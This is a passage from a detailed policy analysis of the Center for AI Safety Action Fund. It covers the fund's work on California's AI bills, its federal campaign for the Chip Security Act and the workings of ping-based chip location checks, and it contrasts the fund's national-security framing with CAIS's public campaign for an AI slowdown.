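The sponsors answered by pointing to the breadth of their coalition. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed more than 100 youth leaders, the Latino Community Foundation, Parents Together and several start-ups, alongside the unions, academics and actors. They were probably not all speaking for effective altruist donors.

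Some had joined for different reasons. Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster, and Astral Codex Ten reports that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its goals with those of the AI safety groups. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that many of those involved knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If he was right, they were poor advocates for the bill's main purpose, but they were not mouthpieces for its donors.

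Even so, a broad coalition doesn't show who paid for the campaign or set its agenda. Much of the broader support came late in the campaign, and some was less independent than it looked. Astral Codex Ten welcomed a favourable article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* as a sign of new allies on the left, then noted that its author, Garrison Lovely, was an effective altruist.

The newsletter From the New World also accused CAIS of misleading people about the summer's amendments. CAIS had advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division", the proposed state office for overseeing AI developers, while the newsletter said Wiener had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. CAIS's description was more accurate, since the final bill kept a board but created no new division.

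### SB 53 passed without the Action Fund

After the veto, Calvin said that the Action Fund remained "committed to advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as the third.

The Action Fund was not on the bill's published lists of supporters either. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed 16 supporters in April 2025, including the sponsors. By 9 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48, and neither the Action Fund nor CAIS was among them. These lists include only organisations that formally registered a position, so the Action Fund could have helped informally. But registering support takes little effort, and other AI safety groups did it, including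 the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Policy.

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill, with whistleblower protections and a plan for the public computing cluster. In July Wiener added duties for AI developers, drawing on a report by experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the change as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law does not set a safety standard. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Wiener dropped them in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so the law does not include the audit requirement at the centre of the Gray Swan dispute.

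Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to boost innovation and protect the public. Economic Security California Action celebrated the end of a "multi-year campaign" in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) and named the campaign's leaders as Wiener, itself, Encode and the "Safe AI Project", presumably the Secure AI Project. The list omitted the Action Fund, even though it had sponsored the bill that began the campaign.

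Calvin worked on SB 53 for Encode, and the experience of Sacramento he brought from the Action Fund helped to pass the bill. Brian McGrail, the other policy lawyer who left for Encode, was still at the Action Fund when SB 53 became law.

The Action Fund's own public work at the time was on federal policy. Of the six posts it lists from March 2025 to March 2026, three are in favour of the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, and none is about a state bill. It published one of the three on 24 September 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the fund backed an effort to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The senators leading that effort, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, had signed the 2024 request for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute.

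The Action Fund has given no known public reason for stopping its work on state legislation. The change followed the veto and coincided with its campaign on chips, but the timing alone does not show whether the reason was strategy, staff or money.

### New York and the fight over pre-emption

New York's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The Assembly committee compared it with SB 53 that September, when Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided on the New York bill.

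| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees and contractors |
| Report on each released model | Required | Not required |

The Action Fund has no known role in the RAISE Act. This is less certain than the Action Fund's absence from the SB 53 lists, because the evidence comes mainly from its own posts, which do not cover everything it does.

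Its position on pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is also unclear. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes a 2026 White House proposal that Congress set national AI policy and override certain state AI laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a law could weaken or remove the duties in SB 53. California's legislature had prepared for a milder possibility by letting a state agency accept compliance with a federal rule in place of those duties, if the rule was at least as strict.

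None of the Action Fund's listed posts is about pre-emption, but it could still have lobbied on the subject. The best place to check is its quarterly federal reports, which name issues and bills.

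## Why did its federal work turn to AI chips?

The Action Fund has given no known public explanation for the change. It most likely came from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that the Action Fund's president, Dan Hendrycks, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. That month, the Action Fund based its advice to the Trump administration on the paper. It has since campaigned for the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to detect AI chips that smugglers divert to China. Congress was still considering the bill in early December 2026.

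People who want to control advanced AI are drawn to chips because chips are hard to copy. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could build such a model.

The CAIS Action Fund makes a shorter version of this argument on its priorities page, where two of the four priorities are mainly about chips. One is manufacturing. The Fund warns that American AI relies almost entirely on chip factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion could cripple American AI while China's kept growing. It wants more federal money for chipmaking, easier immigration for skilled workers and faster permits. The other is the security of computing power. Here the Fund wants stronger enforcement of export controls, a registry of cutting-edge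 chips, and "geofencing", which would make a chip unusable in an unauthorised country.

The priority on malicious use is closest to the Action Fund's work in California. That priority includes whistleblower protections and "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced models.

### From the strategy to a list of requests

*Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The CAIS Action Fund used the same three headings when the administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

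| Part of the strategy | What the Action Fund requested |
|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Strong export controls, mandatory location verification for advanced AI chips, and a licensing and notification system for exported chips |
| Deterrence | More intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and more reporting by developers of frontier models |
| Competitiveness | More chip production at home, easier immigration for AI talent, and secure supplies of drones and robots |

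Deterrence is the most unusual part. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country racing to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This explains why an AI safety group asked for offensive cyber capabilities, since a threat of sabotage deters only if the country making it can carry it out.

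Nonproliferation means keeping what is needed to build dangerous AI away from "rogue actors" and adversaries, much as governments try to do with nuclear material. This goal led to the Action Fund's main campaign and to the suggestion that the AI Safety Institute might work on export controls.

The request for reporting by developers continued an idea from SB 1047, which the Action Fund had supported so that California would know about dangerous models and could protect the public. In Washington, it presented reporting as part of deterring rival countries, a way for the federal government to know more about new AI capabilities.

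The administration took up part of the chip agenda. In its AI Action Plan, it directed officials to explore location verification, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The Action Fund, however, had asked for a mandatory system. Many other groups also gave advice, so the overlap is weak evidence of the Action Fund's influence.

Politics probably helped make chips the main campaign. The new administration was unenthusiastic about "AI safety", but many Republicans and Democrats wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Tallinn had also funded research at CAIS that was relevant to export controls.

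### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The House bill had eight sponsors, four from each party, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the bill and thanked five of the sponsors by name. There is no known evidence that it helped write the text.

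American companies already need a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. But a company in Malaysia, for example, can buy chips legally and then resell them to a buyer in China. The bill would add a check after the sale.

The most recent full text is U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. There are four options:

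- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing

Audits and attestations don't require a chip to be online. The Commerce Department could vary the method by region or company, so a trusted American cloud provider might only have to attest while a little-known reseller had to use location checks.

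The amendment lets the Commerce Department decide some of the details about who must comply. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the available methods and 270 days to propose rules, and it would have to invite comments on which kinds of people and companies the rules cover. An exemption for firms that only manufacture chips for others would apply to companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, but not to designers such as Nvidia.

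The deadlines have grown since Cotton introduced the bill. The table compares his text, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with the version a House committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
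| Companies must report suspected diversion | Within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Required within two years if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years |

Under the March text, stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the bill became law, or never. Rehman, who wants the bill to pass, suspects that industry pressure caused the delays. The June amendment weakened the bill further. Under the amendment, Commerce "may" include the duty to report diversion in its final rule, whereas the March text required Commerce to include it. The amendment also lets Commerce waive any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it finds, among other things, that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness.

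Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. That is close to the registry on the Action Fund's priorities page, but it would be optional.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create enough extra work at the Bureau of Industry and Security for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

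### How a ping can locate a chip

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a set of replies to critics from December 2025, favours ping-based location verification. The Action Fund says that this can place a chip within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. A typical design would work like this:

1. A "landmark" server, whose own location is known, sends the chip a random number.
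2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no further away than half the total time multiplied by that speed:

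*maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × (round-trip time ÷ 2)*

A round trip of 0.8 milliseconds gives 200 × 0.4 = 80 km, or 50 miles. The chip could be anywhere within that circle, so a single server gives a limit on distance and not a position. (A radio link can carry a signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Someone using one for the whole route could stretch the limit to 120 km.)

Delays make the chip look further away than it is. Suppose a chip is 20 km from the server. The signal's round trip takes 0.2 milliseconds, but if network equipment and the signing process add 0.6 milliseconds, the server calculates that the chip could be up to 80 km away. If they add 2 milliseconds, that limit becomes 220 km. The server can reduce the error by sending many pings and using the fastest reply, but a slow network could still cause an honest customer to fail a strict test.

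This also limits what a smuggler can fake, because VPNs, proxies and artificial delays can't speed up a signal. Critics cited in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, say a country like China could use these methods to fool location checks. But if a chip approved for Singapore is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a signal from Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach it and return through fibre. A relay in Singapore doesn't help, because it still has to fetch the chip's signature from Shenzhen.

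The criticism is stronger if the system estimates an exact position from several servers, since a smuggler could shift the result by delaying some replies more than others. The more serious threat is theft of the chip's secret key, which would let another computer in Singapore answer in the chip's place. A smuggler might also tamper with the chip's software or the landmark server. CSIS notes that the bill did not specify how to verify location if someone compromised the protected part of the chip.

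Pings also can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. It might be in China, but it might also be switched off, in storage or behind a firewall. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

A 50-mile limit is often more precise than the bill requires. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answered a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds, it would be within 500 km of the server, ruling out mainland China. Looser limits cost less because they need fewer servers. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

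### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

The Action Fund says that smugglers took an estimated 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The number matches the median estimate in a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The report's estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Action Fund calls its figure an estimate but omits this range, which makes the figure seem much more certain than it is.

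The strength of the argument depends on how many chips were smuggled. The Action Fund's dollar values imply a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 10,000 chips, the low end of the range, would be worth only $360 million to $500 million. The Action Fund also says that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. The median estimate of smuggled chips is 70 per cent of that number, but the low estimate is 5 per cent.

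Other evidence suggests that the trade is large. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that also supports the bill, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $50,000 each, that would be at least 20,000 chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. This evidence doesn't establish the total for 2024, but it makes the lowest estimates less plausible as a guide to later years.

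CSIS cites a much higher figure of more than a million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. That number is not comparable because it covers several years and refers to chips that Nvidia had deliberately made less powerful.

The Action Fund's claims about how the smuggled chips were used are less well supported. In its endorsement, it says they powered everything from Chinese military missile simulations to the surveillance of Uyghurs. Elsewhere, its missile example is an American company that paid $140 million after pleading guilty, but that case concerned chip software, so checking where chips are would not have prevented the offense.

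### The objections and the replies

Nvidia's slogan on the subject was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied "Neither do we", and said that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the protection, because the relevant clause says only that the bill does not *direct* Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or anything that undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It does not ban companies from adding them, or mention backdoors by name. The clause was not in Cotton's original bill and first appears in a July 2025 redraft, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

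The Action Fund's technical answer is better. Ping software would report a chip's rough location but not the data the chip was processing, and it could not switch the chip off. Companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. The Action Fund replied that the method would use security features already in the chips and so would add no new hardware vulnerabilities. The software could still give hackers a way in, since any program that answers messages from outside can contain mistakes. The added risk is probably modest for data centres whose chips already report their temperature and power use, but it would be greater for sites that deliberately keep their chips off the internet.

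Trade associations raised those "air-gapped" sites as a separate objection, saying that the sites could not comply at all. The objection was valid for the original text, which required location verification but listed no offline methods. The later versions address it by allowing audits and attestations, but this weakens security somewhat. Rehman notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for an inspector's visit. Attestations depend on the honesty of the company making them.

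The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before Congress required it. The Action Fund called this a catch-22, because only deployment could provide that proof. It added that Nvidia had described the software as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips.

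Later evidence favours the Action Fund. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's staff had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Even if Foster is right, software that works for cooperative customers may not withstand a determined government, so the industry's request for testing was reasonable. The June amendment allows for some testing through a 210-day study before any rules.

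The objection about competitiveness is harder to judge. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said tracking could make American chip companies "less competitive". CSIS compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let the American government read encrypted messages and that gave foreign competitors a chance to advertise their independence. Customers may distrust chips with tracking even though, as the Action Fund rightly says, pings would not read anyone's data. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, and no law required such features.

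The Action Fund argues that verification would increase exports, because Commerce could approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia if it knew where the chips went. In June 2026 six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made the same case to congressional leaders, predicting faster approvals and larger deals. These companies could also gain business from the bill, which would require better tracking through hardware or software, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. CBO, by contrast, expected the bill to increase the number of licences Commerce denied. The June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require it to relax any, so the promised growth in sales depends on later decisions.

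The Action Fund's list of replies doesn't address one of the best objections, that a chip's location shows little about who is using it. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. The bill might still make smuggling harder, but it could push some buyers towards renting, and stopping that would take separate rules for cloud companies.

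### The disagreement over geofencing

The Action Fund has taken two positions on whether a smuggled chip should stop working. On its priorities page, it supports geofencing to ensure chips "become unusable" in unauthorised countries. In its December 2025 replies, it praises the bill for not requiring geofencing or kill switches, and says a chip with ping software would keep running normally even after someone moved it.

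The kind of geofencing on the priorities page is a kill switch triggered by a chip's location. The Action Fund could consistently support it as a long-term goal while backing a milder bill for now, but "Neither do we" suggests that it opposes kill switches altogether. The priorities page may have been out of date, although it still included geofencing in January 2026.

The bill moved in the same direction. Cotton's version would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to remote shutdown. The July 2025 redraft deleted that study and added the clause on kill switches. These changes probably made the bill easier to pass, but they also mean that smuggled chips would be detected without being disabled. A buyer in China could keep using them, and the penalties would fall on any exporter or middleman American authorities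 could reach.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Huizenga gave the vote as 42–0 in a press release, *UNANIMOUS*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Committees sometimes hold a voice vote and then a recorded one, which may explain the difference. Huizenga said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and supported its AI Action Plan.

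Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga's June amendment appears to have been written for the House version, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

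Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December before the Senate Banking Committee, which has had Cotton's bill since May 2025. The Action Fund had earlier criticised Huang for claiming that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as telling the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his prepared statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them.

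That testimony supports the Action Fund's claim that smuggling is real, but not its estimate of the scale or its preferred remedy. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks would not stop this kind of remote use.

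Meanwhile, the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, had given the chip bills new momentum. On the day of the hearing, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. Congress had not yet decided whether the final defence bill would include location verification.

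## How does it present itself compared with the Center for AI Safety?

CAIS says its purpose is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. The Action Fund at first used the same phrase, but by 2026 its home page led with American leadership and national security threats. Since October 2026 CAIS has been asking the public to demand a global slowdown in AI, while the Action Fund has urged the United States to "stay ahead in the race".

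### How the mission statements diverged

CAIS has hardly changed how it describes itself. In its terms of use dated March 2023, which accompany the Center for AI Safety's *Privacy Policy*, it calls itself a nonprofit that "reduces societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" through research, community building and safety standards. Its November 2026 home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, gives nearly the same mission. The main difference is that CAIS now writes of "advocating for" safety standards, while on its 2024 tax return it wrote of "promoting" them.

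The Action Fund at first presented itself much as CAIS did, except that it also lobbied. In *Policy Generalist*, a job advert online by May 2024, it promised to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI" through state and federal policy. The recruit would work on language models with "extraordinarily hazardous capabilities" and spend the first six months on California. The advert does not mention China, chips or national security.

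| Date | Organisation | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CAIS | Reduce "societal-scale risks" through research, community building and safety standards |
| 2023 tax return | Action Fund | Promote policies that "reduce societal-scale risks" |
| May 2024 | Action Fund | Promote policies to reduce "societal-scale risks" |
| 2024 tax return, signed November 2025 | Action Fund | Same as in 2023 |
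| 2026 home page | Action Fund | "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats |
| November 2026 home page | CAIS | Reduce "societal-scale risks" through research, field-building and advocacy for standards |

The tax returns don't reliably show when the change happened, because organisations often copy the mission line from one year to the next. The IRS received the 2023 return on 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ, and the Action Fund used the same sentence a year later, well after it had made chips its main campaign.

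The CAIS Action Fund's policy priorities page is better evidence of when the change happened. On it, the group asks the United States to lead in convening the international network of "AI Safety Institutes", a name the American institute gave up in June 2025, so the page was probably written before then. It already emphasizes China, Taiwan and export controls, so the change probably came between May 2024 and mid-2025. The change may have begun before Trump returned to office, so it wasn't necessarily a response to the new administration.

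The older concern still appears in less prominent places on the website. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund asks donors to help "reduce global-scale risk from artificial intelligence", and the priorities and team pages both mention "global-scale risks". A banner across the site advertises a proposal "to prevent catastrophic escalation". The home, priorities and team pages no longer mention extinction, the subject of the statement that made CAIS famous. CAIS still displays that statement on its own home page.

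### What ties them together in public

The Action Fund's website is a subdomain of CAIS's. Its 2024 job advert told applicants to write to a CAIS address and ended by calling the employer "The Center of AI Safety". Both organisations have used Suite 1501 at 555 Montgomery Street in San Francisco, according to the Action Fund's 2024 return and CAIS's page for workplace donors on Benevity.

They also share Dan Hendrycks, though the Action Fund doesn't always say so. When it based its March 2025 recommendations on *Superintelligence Strategy*, it introduced him as "CAIS founder" and left out that he was its own president. A reader could easily have thought one organisation was endorsing another's research.

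The Center for AI Safety is more open about the connection. Its late 2025 advert, *Expression of Interest*, calls the Action Fund "our affiliated organization", and its 2026 advert, *Chief of Staff (Public Engagement)*, calls it "our sister organization in DC".

CAIS also counts the Action Fund's results among its own. Its review of 2024 named advocacy as one of its three pillars and devoted that section to the Action Fund's lobbying, SB 1047 and the launch event the two groups held together in Washington. The review ended by asking readers for tax-deductible donations to CAIS. Readers impressed by the lobbying might therefore have given money to CAIS instead of the Action Fund, which did most of it.

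CAIS also does some of the policy work itself. By November 2024 it was advertising for someone to set its own federal advocacy strategy and prepare its staff for meetings with Congress. The hire would also work with the Action Fund "to ensure alignment on advocacy and policy priorities", according to the job advertisement, *Federal Policy Lead*. CAIS paid a policy lead about $213,000 in 2024, much more than the Action Fund paid its senior policy counsel.

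So the two groups' work overlaps more than their legal separation suggests. CAIS does research, trains people and talks to the public, but it also advises officials. The Action Fund's home page is about Washington and "bipartisan AI policy", and its publications are short statements on bills and federal plans. It listed AI safety research as a key programme on its tax returns, but none of the six posts on its news page is a research paper. Even on chips, CAIS did some of the groundwork. In August 2024 it held a workshop for 20 people on governing computing power, and 14 of them were professors who specialise in hardware security.

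### Why did a safety group join a campaign for faster science?

On 29 April 2025 the Action Fund joined the coalition behind the American Science Acceleration Project, through which Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich hope to make American science ten times faster by 2030. That would require steady growth of about 58 per cent a year for five years. The Action Fund did not explain how to measure the speed of science.

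In a two-paragraph post, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised to support "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure". It gave biosecurity and clean energy as examples of problems that AI could help solve, and said it hoped the United States would lead the world in "safe, strategic scientific innovation".

This is an odd commitment for an organisation founded to reduce the risks of AI. More computing power and investment could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and although the post calls the investment "responsible", it names no safety measure that the project should adopt. CAIS's own researchers had warned about something similar the year before. In their work on "safetywashing", they found that scores on many supposed safety tests mostly track a model's general capability, and argued that much safety work therefore wasn't improving anything separate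 from capability.

The Action Fund did not distinguish between models that predict the behaviour of proteins and general systems that can plan and act by themselves, and "AI, compute" covers both. That distinction would support a reasonable defence of its position, because scientists might get a lot of benefit from AI without anyone building a superintelligence. Better protection against engineered diseases would also reduce one of the dangers that CAIS studies.

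The Action Fund most likely joined Rounds and Heinrich's project because it was an easy way to stay on good terms with them. Both had supported funding for the AI Safety Institute. The Action Fund has posted nothing about the project since.

### CAIS asks the public for a slowdown

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) said it had launched three initiatives in a week to mobilise online creators, the music industry and others. Team Human is very likely one of them. *AISN #83*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, describes it as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

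The campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says bluntly that AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity but "could also be the last". The campaign wants the United States, China and other major countries to slow down together, under a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also backs a call not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public consents.

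Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. The engineering YouTuber Mark Rober has 83.1 million of these and the science channel Kurzgesagt another 25.6 million. The total counts people once for each channel they follow, and subscribing doesn't mean someone has signed. The creators' motives also vary, with one signing mainly to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation.

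CAIS explained its reasoning in the 2026 advert, calling public awareness "the single biggest bottleneck in AI safety" and saying it was building a team to work on it. Other groups had already reached the same view. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were approaching science educators and people who post about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. It also reported the objection that forecasts of disaster overestimate existing technology.

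Because Team Human's pledge names no bill, CAIS can probably treat much of the campaign as public education, which is not subject to the limits on lobbying by charities. As a result, the charity is now making a more radical demand than its lobbying affiliate.

| | Action Fund | Team Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | "stay ahead in the race" | "slow down AI" |
| China | A rival to deter and deny chips | A partner in a joint slowdown |
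| AI chips | Verify the location of exported chips | Track and guard the chips used for frontier AI |
| Main audience | Lawmakers and officials | The public |

The two come closest in the chips row. An agreement to slow down would be worth little if governments couldn't tell where the chips were, so technology developed to catch smugglers might later help to verify a treaty. The Action Fund's priorities page also supports American involvement in AI safety at the G20 and working with other countries to "enable verification". But the Chip Security Act applies only to exported chips, so it would provide no information about data centres in the United States, and China could not accept a slowdown that left those out.

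### Does national security language help or harm?

The practical argument for the language is that it helps the Action Fund gain access to lawmakers. Chip smuggling interests members of both parties and is a problem a specific agency can act on, while neither is true of "societal-scale risk" by itself. The Chip Security Act had four House sponsors from each party, whereas the legislators behind SB 1047 were all Democrats.

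That comparison isn't quite fair, since the bills dealt with different subjects in different legislatures. Two Republican senators also signed the January 2024 letter asking for money for an institute with "Safety" in its name, so the older language could still win Republican support in Congress that year. It probably became a handicap later, when the new administration showed its dislike of the term.

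Some people would also say the language is accurate. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, felt strongly about managing AI's potential for catastrophe. Beall co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm whose report for the State Department treated advanced AI as a significant national security risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. On this view, a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is a security threat in the ordinary sense.

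The opposing worry is that talk of American leadership will speed up the competition that makes AI dangerous. Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on donors' money, has helped arrange $300,000 for a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace project on the catastrophic risks of AI competition between the United States and China. The charity points to a November 2024 report urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards artificial general intelligence. A lawmaker who hears that America must stay ahead might well think such a program is a good idea.

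*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), an article for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, emphasizes voters instead. Wiblin argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet very important to them. Wiblin thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if the issue became its top priority. This is close to the thinking behind Team Human, and it makes careful language for politicians look less necessary, because they would be responding to their constituents.

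Wiblin and Founders Pledge make general arguments and don't criticize the Action Fund in particular. The awkwardness is mostly within the Action Fund's own positions. According to its strategy, a country racing to dominate others through AI should expect sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to win the race.

The Action Fund was clearly thinking about presentation by 2024, when it sought a recruit comfortable with "comms/perception issues, and making appropriate pragmatic compromises". But it would be too strong to say that its language hides the fear of extinction, since it carries CAIS's name and links its work to Hendrycks, and any congressional aide could quickly find the extinction statement.

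How much the Action Fund loses by this compromise depends on which danger matters most. CAIS's introductory course, offered with the teaching platform Coursera, covers malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control. National security language suits malicious use very well. It may make competitive pressures worse, and it does little to address loss of control, because a model that nobody can control is just as dangerous if it is American. The language therefore works for a bill about smuggled chips. It would be much less useful if the Action Fund next wanted Congress to restrain American developers, since it has spent two years telling Congress that they need to stay ahead.

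### Has the Action Fund gone quiet?

In mid-November 2026, the latest item on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's news page was its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, dated 2 March, more than eight months earlier. The longest previous gap between items, from April to September 2025, was just under five months.

But the page has never been a good record of what the Action Fund does. Its oldest post dates from March 2025, so it omits SB 1047 and all of 2024, the busiest year for which there are accounts. It also omits the House letter on NIST funding that the Action Fund signed in April 2026, a month after the group supposedly went silent. The Action Fund's entry in the federal lobbying register changed at the end of July, though that could have been a clerical update.

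Lobbying reports would be better evidence. The reports for the first three quarters of 2026 were due by 20 October and would show whether spending had fallen from the 2025 average of $77,500 a quarter. Tax returns arrive too late to help.

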